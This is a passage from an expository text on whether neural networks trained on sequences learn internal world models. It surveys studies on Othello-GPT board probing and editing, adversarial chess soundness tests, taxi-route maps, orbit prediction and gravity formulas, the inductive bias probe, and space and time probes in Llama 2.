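To find out why, Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% of the runs from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from one news collection. Writers who always avoided redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most about one time in 22,000. Some of the redundancy is repetition for emphasis, as when a customer complains of finding a lemon in a beer and adds that it was not an orange. More than a third consists of summaries and conclusions. For example, one Wikipedia writer says that the known sphenacodonts, a group of extinct animals, were carnivores except for certain therapsids, and that *Glaucosaurus* was neither a therapsid nor a carnivore, then concludes that it was very likely an edaphosaur.

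People often give their reasons before their conclusions, because the reasons make the conclusions easier to understand. When Merrill and colleagues added this habit to their mathematical model of a writer, the score could reverse as it had in the real language models. Adding a habit of repeating things in case the reader missed them did not explain the reversal. On this account, a network trained on such text would learn to predict a conclusion after its premises because the people who wrote the text had drawn such conclusions themselves.

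Merrill and colleagues note that errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal. Shared vocabulary is another possible cause, because entailed sentences in these collections often reuse words from the sentence before them, and networks of this kind tend to copy words they have just seen. Bender and Koller had already cited work showing that an earlier network did well on one of the same collections by relying on this overlap, but scored significantly below chance on examples that researchers wrote so that overlap pointed to the wrong answer.

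## Othello: a board found inside a model trained only on moves

The entailment studies measured relations between sentences. To find out whether a network also tracks the situation the sentences describe, researchers need a subject whose complete state they can write down. That is impossible for a war but easy for a board game, because a short program can work out the position from the list of moves.

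In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

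A written record of an Othello game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. If it begins "E3 D3", Black's disc on E3 turns the white disc on E4 black, and White's disc on D3 then turns the black disc on D4 white. White now holds D3, D4 and D5, Black holds E3, E4 and E5, and Black can legally play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. The record doesn't include which discs changed colour, who holds each square or which moves are legal, and D4 can never appear in it because a disc sits there from the start.

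### Learning from moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue records of Othello moves. (Three of them later wrote the world-model criteria that use the robot vacuum cleaner as an example.) Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The network's parameters began as random numbers, so nothing in it initially indicated that C4 lies next to C5, or that there was a board.

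One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. On games held back from training, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second version's 5.17% of the time. An untrained network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time.

Memorising games can't explain this. Black has four possible opening moves, including C5. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20 million games that never began with C5, and its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in its training data.

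A large enough collection of rules of thumb about moves might do as well, so the team trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a layer, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more it got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

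*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that Mitchell was unimpressed at first because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to compute the board position itself. If the network's activity were only a compressed list of the moves, the probe could learn to replay the game and report the position. The comparison with an untrained network only partly answers this objection, since training might just make the list of moves easier for the probe to use.

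### Flipping one disc inside the network

Li and colleagues then edited the board they had found:

1. They gave the network the first part of a game and read the current board from its activity with the probe.
2. They chose one square and wrote down an altered board, identical except for that square.
3. They held the probe fixed and changed the network's activity in small steps until the probe reported the altered board.
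4. They let the network compute its next layer and repeated the edit there, and so on to the last layer. Without this, later layers would bring back the old board from activity at earlier moves, which nobody had edited.
5. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Each small step in the third stage follows the formula

x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

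where x is the activity, L is the probe's loss when measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of the step.

In the game that begins "E3 D3", an experimenter might change D4 from white back to black on the network's internal board. Black could then no longer play C4, because the neighbouring disc would be Black's own. But D2 and D6 would become legal, since a single white disc would stand between each of them and D4. If the network uses its internal board, it should stop predicting C4 and start predicting D2 and D6, even though the move record is still "E3 D3".

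The team tried 1,000 such edits, counting an error for every illegal move among the top predictions and for every legal move missing from them. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 edits, the altered boards could not be reached in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is evidence for the use condition, which a probe can't provide because it only reads the network's activity. The edit changes the internal board but not the list of moves, so if the predictions change to fit the new board, they depend on it. The predictions also change for the right squares. Turning D4 black makes D2 legal only because D3 is white, so the network combines the edited square with its neighbours. The method also works on boards that no legal game can reach, so the edit can't just be switching the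 network to another game from its training.

Li and colleagues also edited squares one at a time to measure how much each affected a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting the moves of experts who look at the whole board.

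### Mine and yours

The linear probe had failed because it was trained to classify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

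The labels make sense in hindsight because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules. To recover the colour, a probe has to compute whether a disc is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, either of which makes it black. A small neural network can compute this either-or combination, but a weighted sum can't.

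Editing became simpler too. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer:

x′ = x + α × d

where d is the direction that the linear probe had learned for "mine". This reduced the average errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

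This result changed Mitchell's mind, because a linear probe is too weak to replay a game. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. The finding has held up since. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe reaches 99.4% on 1,000 new games.

Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve. A square is occupied if its token has already appeared in the record, so a simple function can tell empty squares from full ones without the network. Getting the colours right is more impressive, because they depend on all the captures so far.

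### Many small rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board. In 2024 a group of students in a training programme that Nanda had created concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron applies roughly this rule: if a player has just moved on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. The rule can be wrong only if the move didn't capture along that row, and other rules in later layers usually correct the error. It doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

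The students found something similar in how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal, and in three layers the students found neurons that detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which helps predict legal moves because edge and corner squares are seldom legal early on.

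Nanda and colleagues had already found hints of shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. But edits to the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the internal board and simpler cues.

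The heuristics are how the network computes the board and, in part, how it uses it, so they don't show that the board is missing. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which uses decision trees to describe individual neurons, keeps the same two-step account, in which the network first updates the board and then predicts legal moves from it. The heuristics do count against the strong standard, because many local rules that sometimes conflict are not a single consistent procedure. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions fairly well, and doubts that they would adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That test would be hard for any network with 60 tokens, because it has no tokens for the new squares.

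The network's design may also be partly responsible for its use of local rules. A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it cannot update the board move by move and has to assemble the position from partial results. Local rules may be a reasonable way to do that. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because they could never store so many separate rules.

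The strong standard also requires that a system be able to run its internal model forward. Millière and Buckner point out that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves on its internal board. Training did not reward looking ahead in the version trained on random games, because it doesn't help predict a random move.

### Chess models under attack

In 2025 researchers repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features, so the result was not limited to one small network. But finding similar features doesn't show that every network uses them, and games chosen at random rarely reach the positions where local rules fail.

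In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions in chess. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

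An adversary then played White against each network, always choosing the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was sound. Against those trained on random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games. Game length alone can't account for this, since a network with a 0.25% chance of error on every move would make an illegal move in only about 17% of games with 75 replies.

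One network, trained on 16 million human games by ordinary next-token prediction, resisted the adversary much better when attacks began from openings in the training data. The adversary then succeeded only about 38% of the time, but the rate rose to 86% when Balogh and Jelasity began with 60 random legal moves instead. They suspect that a network trained on good play tends to bring the game back to familiar positions, which hides what it hasn't learned about the rules.

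Soundness is a very strict test, since most people who know the rules of chess would also make illegal moves if they played from a spoken list of moves. It is more telling that many of the networks trained to predict all the legal moves at once became extremely unreliable after move 150, the limit in the training games. The legal moves in a position depend very little on how long the game has lasted, so this suggests the networks learned rules tied to the move number.

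Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that their networks use the boards that probes find in them. If a network makes an illegal move because its internal board is wrong, the move should be legal on the probe's board. They had the adversary choose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible, then checked whether the network's illegal moves were legal on that board. For the networks trained on 16 million human games, only 2% to 19% were. In most cases the probe had the relevant squares right, but the network still made an illegal move.

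This conflicts with earlier chess studies. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), editing the internal board in those studies shifted the predicted moves as expected. The difference may be because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the board was clearest before the last layer, and the most effective edits began halfway through the network. By the last layer, a chess network may already have used its board to choose a move, so whatever remains of the board no longer affects the choice. Their result is good evidence of unreliable rules, but weaker evidence that the board plays no part in choosing moves.

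### Why predicting moves rewards tracking the board

Training only ever scored Othello-GPT on the next move, so it is not obvious why it should store a whole board. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer an explanation based on the theory of optimal prediction. They imagine a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for every hidden state and updates these probabilities with each token. If bᵢ is the probability of state i, then after token x the new probability of state j is

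b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The full set of probabilities is the predictor's belief state.

One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, coin toss, where the coin toss gives 0 or 1, and we start listening at a random point. If we hear "01", the coin toss must come next. If we hear "10", either the 0 was the coin toss and another 0 comes next, or the 1 was the coin toss and another 1 comes next, with equal chances. So the next token has a one-half chance of being 0 in both cases. But after "01" and the coin toss, the following token is certain to be 0, while after "10" and another 0, it is certain to be 1. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same would therefore predict the next token just as well, but the one after it less accurately.

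That argument applies strictly to a predictor that carries only a summary of the past from step to step. A transformer can look back at the whole record, so it might not have to store distinctions before it needs them. Shai and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states. For one source, the theory predicts that the ideal belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from the network's activity reproduced that pattern. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

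Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly matched the differences between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. They did not edit the belief states, so the experiments support the information condition but do not test the use condition.

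In Othello both players see the whole board, and the position and whose turn it is determine which moves can follow. The moves so far leave no uncertainty about the position, so the belief state is the board. Two positions can allow the same moves now but different ones three turns later, so training favours keeping track of every disc. A network with 512 numbers per layer cannot hold a separate number for each possible board, so it must compress the information. One way is to record each square separately, as Othello-GPT appears to do. However, the theory describes the best possible predictor, and a real network can fall short of it by using shortcuts that lose little accuracy. That fits the late-game positions, where the probes' readings of the board also became less accurate.

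### From boards to history and science

Othello-GPT weakens any general claim that a network trained only on sequences can learn nothing about what produces them. The board never appeared in its training data, yet its predictions depended on an internal representation of the board. The network still resembles the octopus in one respect, because nothing connects that representation to a physical board. Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether language models use real-world structures in a similar way.

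The training conditions were unusually favourable. All 20 million games were legal, and the position was all there was to learn. A history book reflects its author's style, politics and mistakes as well as its subject, and two books on Waterloo may contradict each other. The network also had 25 million parameters for a single game, whereas a language model shares its parameters among thousands of subjects. Sharing might push the language model towards compact representations that serve many purposes, or leave it with only crude rules for each subject.

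The experiments are also harder to repeat outside Othello. To train the board probe, the experimenters needed the correct state of every square at every move. They could label a passage about Waterloo with dates, places and the names of commanders, but there is no agreed list of what makes up the state of a battle. They also needed to know what should change after an edit. Turning D4 black makes two moves legal and one illegal. If we could remove the Prussians from a language model's internal account of Waterloo, historians would disagree about who would have won. An adversary has the same problem, since it needs a program that can recognise an illegal move. In science, programs can check units, sums and some predictions, but not whether an explanation identifies the right cause.

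A network trained on prose may also have less need to track the situation. An Othello game record lists only the moves, so the network has to work out the position from them. But a historian describing a battle reminds readers who holds the ridge and which troops have arrived, and a network can often copy these facts from a few sentences back.

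## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the map or the law

Othello-GPT predicted moves well and represented the board internally, but good predictions don't guarantee that a network has such a structure. Two studies led by Keyon Vafa of Harvard University tested networks on the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets, where researchers can also compare a network with the known truth. The networks in both studies predicted almost perfectly but failed when the team changed the task slightly.

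### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started with public records of where taxi rides began and ended. They turned each ride into a list of its origin, its destination, a series of turns such as "N NE E", and an end token. The networks never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

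The records don't include the turns that drivers took, so the team generated routes in three ways and trained separate networks on each kind. One set contained the shortest routes. Another contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks through the city.

On new pairs of intersections, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. The networks' top choice for the next turn was almost always legal. A linear probe on each network's last layer identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

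Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map these answers implied by collecting routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drawing the streets that the routes would need. Their program used real streets where it could and added a new one only when a turn was impossible in the real city. Even so, the map from the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass above other streets. About a fifth of that network's routes were invalid, but when the team put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

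The team then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
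| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly one route in three would include a detour. About that share failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail. A driver with a map could plan a new route from the new corner. The random-walk network did far better, but its success rate fell to 51% when the team used the least likely legal turn for three quarters of the moves.

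### Same corner, different corner

We can learn little from a single turn about whether a network tracks the taxi's location. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

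A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode suggests a better test. In a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, any two states that really differ have some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many moves long. The team based two checks on this:

- **Compression:** two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. For example, "east, north" and "north, east" can lead to the same corner of a block. The experimenter samples 30 continuations from the network after one route and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. Accepting a continuation means giving every turn in it a probability above 1%. A single rejection fails the pair.
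- **Distinction:** routes to different corners should allow different continuations. The experimenter finds short continuations that are legal from only one of the corners and checks whether the network accepts them after the right route and rejects them after the wrong one.

The random-walk network scored 0.50 on compression, but 1.00 when the team looked only one turn ahead. The networks trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 without traffic and 0.05 with it. On distinction, the random-walk network identified almost all the continuations that separated two corners, while the other two identified 20% and 24%.

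The team also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it gave consistent answers about further clues in only 21% of cases. This is a strict measure, because one inconsistency among five further clues counted as a failure.

### A sound map with errors of position

A taxi can take an impossible turn because its map is wrong or because its position on a correct map is wrong. Tests of a network's output can't easily distinguish these explanations, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026).

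The researchers averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get a pattern for it. They could identify 99.6% of intersections at least nine times in ten by comparing new activity with these patterns. Linear probes also recovered the destination of a legal turn in 89% of cases at intersections left out of the probes' training.

They then changed the taxi's location in the network's internal representation. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the pattern for its current corner and added the pattern for another corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn from the new corner. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they used a random intersection's pattern. The network therefore has a map by the weak standard, since its internal relations match the streets and its turns depend on those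 relations.

The network's errors come largely from overlap among the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections. When the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on journeys unlike those in the training data. The test pairs were typically 32 moves apart, while training routes began about nine moves from their destination.

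When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the network represented the right corner for both routes. The 94 pairs that failed did so later, during difficult continuations.

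So the impossible streets are not good evidence that the random-walk network's map is incoherent, but the original conclusion holds up much better for the other two networks. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with traffic, even though both had given valid routes at least 96% of the time. The choice of training routes probably explains much of the difference. A random walk can take any legal street next, so knowing all the streets helps to predict it. Shortest routes include no examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

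### Ten million solar systems

Planetary orbits allow a different kind of success without the underlying law. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

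Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet stayed on a single ellipse.

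The team recorded positions every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 1/70 as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and used the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next positions.

Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved. After 100 steps based on its own predictions, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

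### Five formulas for gravity

The team then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. The task was not inherently difficult, because the input already contained the planet's position, the force always points towards the Sun, and the team had rescaled the forces so that their size within an orbit depended only on distance. A simple method that used the two most similar known cases predicted the forces well when it was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

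In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas:

1. F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)
2. F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
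3. F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
4. F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
5. F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. Their values also vary by less than a factor of two, because the cosine of any number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. When the team ran the same search on the simple method's answers, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

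Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion may be that its answers follow no simple law, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns a result even when the numbers have no simple pattern.

A light planet and a heavier one can follow the same ellipse around a star, but the force on the heavier one is greater, so one could object that the network had no way to know the planets' masses. Because only the distance varied within each orbit, the team partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, in which both bodies move noticeably. This time the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r, which at least makes the force weaken with distance but is still wrong.

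### Three language models on the same task

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and the model had to supply the remaining forces. The prompt explained that the planet orbited the sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

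Most of the answers were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* lists the recovered formulas as F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude, neither of which includes the distance.

The test was small, with only five systems, so the formula search had just five values of each mass to work with. Newton's law is in many textbooks, so the models could almost certainly have stated it. They may have failed to recognise that it applied, or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly. Explaining physics in words tests a different ability, and researchers have asked for such explanations from a language model trained only on text from before 1900.

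A newer model produced a sensible law under easier conditions. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 could run 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world with gravity. It proposed an attraction proportional to 1/r and identified this as the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. But the benchmark explicitly asks for a law, so the model didn't have to notice that the numbers were forces.

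### The inductive bias probe

The force tests look for one particular law. Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to test more generally whether a network adapts as if it had a given model of the subject. The experimenter invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, fine-tunes a separate copy of the network on each task, and examines each copy's answers to new inputs. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's internal activity.

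When there are finitely many states and every answer is 0 or 1, the probe has two measures. The first is respecting state, or R-IB:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

The other is distinguishing state, or D-IB:

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

One of the team's test systems was a walker on a line of up to five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it in place. Consider four inputs on the five-position line:

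- A is "R", which ends at position 2.
- B is "R R L", which also ends at position 2.
- C is "R R", which ends at position 3.
- D is "R R R L", which also ends at position 3.

The experimenter labels each position 0 or 1 at random. There are four ways to label positions 2 and 3, so suppose we run one task for each. The table shows the answers that three imaginary networks give to A, B, C and D, in that order.

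| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Network using position | Network using allowed moves | Network using last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

Two pairs, AB and CD, have the same state, giving eight comparisons over the four tasks. The network that uses position gives matching answers in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. Four pairs, AC, AD, BC and BD, have different states, giving 16 comparisons. The network's answers match in eight of these, all in tasks where both positions have the same label, so its D-IB is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5. A network that gets every label right can't have a D-IB above 0.5, and the team rescales the published scores so that 1 is perfect.

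The network that uses allowed moves can't separate the two positions, because both allow the walker to go left, go right or stay. Its R-IB is also 1, but its answers match in all 16 comparisons between different states, so its D-IB is 0. The network that uses the last move has an R-IB of 4/8 = 0.5 and a D-IB of 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

On the five-position line, a transformer had rescaled scores of 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Answers about orbits are continuous, so the team measured how well one answer predicted another across 100 small tasks. The orbit network often gave similar answers for very different states, and it often gave different answers when the states were very similar.

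In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training improved neither score. However, when both networks were fine-tuned to report which colour had more discs, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Training had therefore taught the network something useful about the board. A network can represent the board, as Othello-GPT does, and also keep information about the order of moves, so fine-tuning on a small set of random labels may lead it to use the move order instead of the board.

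### Grouping situations by what can come next

The real networks behaved somewhat like the imaginary one that uses legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested them on pairs of different Othello boards. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same, both in Othello and on the line. When the team fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often still had exactly the right legal moves.

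Next-token training allows this because, as in the coin-toss pattern, different states can give the next token the same probabilities. At positions 2, 3 and 4, the walker goes left, goes right or stays with probability 1/3 each, so a network that treats these positions as the same can predict the next token just as well. The difference between the positions affects only later tokens, and a network can be very accurate without tracking it reliably.

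Changing what the network has to predict can help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression on the shortest taxi routes when a network learns to predict several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds the task of predicting the network's own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks. They recovered 95% of street connections from the network with this extra task and 82% from the one without it.

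A network that groups intersections by legal moves can also have a detailed map. In the large random-walk network, 91% of intersections had patterns most similar to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, yet Beckmann and colleagues could still tell almost all of them apart. A smaller network seems to have learned the groups first and the individual intersections later. The grouping also made errors of position less harmful, because a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was then often legal at the right one.

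### From Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa's team trained it. Liu's team built three general assumptions into the training of their own transformers.

The first is that nearby places should have similar representations. Each of the 7,000 bins started with its own random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues probed Vafa's released network for the bins' coordinates, they got an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. They replaced the tokens with the coordinates.

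Their second assumption is that predictions should remain stable after small errors. With coordinates instead of tokens, errors built up quickly and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the best noise level, coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size they tried. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than tokens on large training sets, which may explain why Vafa's team found that tokens worked better.

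Finally, they assumed that the next position depends only on the recent past, and limited the network to the last two positions. A linear probe could then read the gravitational force from its activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network that received up to 100 positions. For the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, the network with up to 100 positions scored higher, at about 0.998, compared with 0.9 for the network with two.

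A short calculation shows why two positions favour forces. Without gravity, a planet would continue in a straight line, and its next position would be twice its current position minus its previous one. Gravity adds a correction:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + a × Δt²

Here a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass, and Δt is the time between positions. For a circular orbit of radius 1 in the units that Liu and colleagues use, the acceleration is also 1 and Δt is 0.2. If the planet's horizontal coordinate is now 1 and was 0.980 one step earlier, a straight line would take it to 1.020, but its true next value is 0.980. The difference of −0.040 matches the gravitational correction of −1 × 0.2². To predict well from two positions, the network has to compute something equivalent to that correction.

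A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues got better long-range predictions this way, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise in any one position. So training a network to predict as accurately as possible may favour Kepler's method over Newton's, and in that respect their results support Vafa's.

The reply refines the orbit study but doesn't refute it. It shows that a transformer can represent gravitational forces without being given their formula. But the assumption that two positions are enough already contains part of Newton's physics, and it works here because every simulated star has the same mass. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not how sharply its path bends. In Vafa's data, star masses varied tenfold, so a network would need at least a third position.

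Liu and colleagues also ran different tests from Vafa's team. Their probes support the information condition, but they didn't fine-tune the network on a new task, as Vafa's team had done. They also didn't extract a formula from the network or change the force encoded inside it to see whether the predicted orbit changed.

The network that fits ellipses may also meet the weak standard for having a model of the subject, since an ellipse is a true description of these orbits. The strong standard would distinguish it from a network that can use Newton's law. If the star suddenly became five per cent heavier, Newton's law would give the planet's new path, but the old ellipse would not. Liu and colleagues didn't test either network on that problem.

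## Places, dates and sums inside large language models

In the taxi and orbit studies, researchers could compare a network with a complete record of the truth. Nobody has such a record for everything in a large language model's training text, but some of the facts in it are numbers that anyone can look up or calculate, such as a city's coordinates, the date a person died or the sum of two numbers. Researchers have searched for these numbers inside the models.

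### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world and a timeline of history from Llama 2, a family of open language models. They used the base models, which had been trained only to predict the next token, so anything they found had come from that training.

They collected six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, ran each name through the network and recorded the internal activity at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to read the coordinates or dates from this activity. The table gives the probes' R² (1 is a perfect match) on names not used in training them.

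| Names | Number | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

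Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the network seems to build up the information gradually from the name. The probes were least accurate on the New York list, probably because few texts mention the city's individual schools and bridges.

### A map or a list of countries

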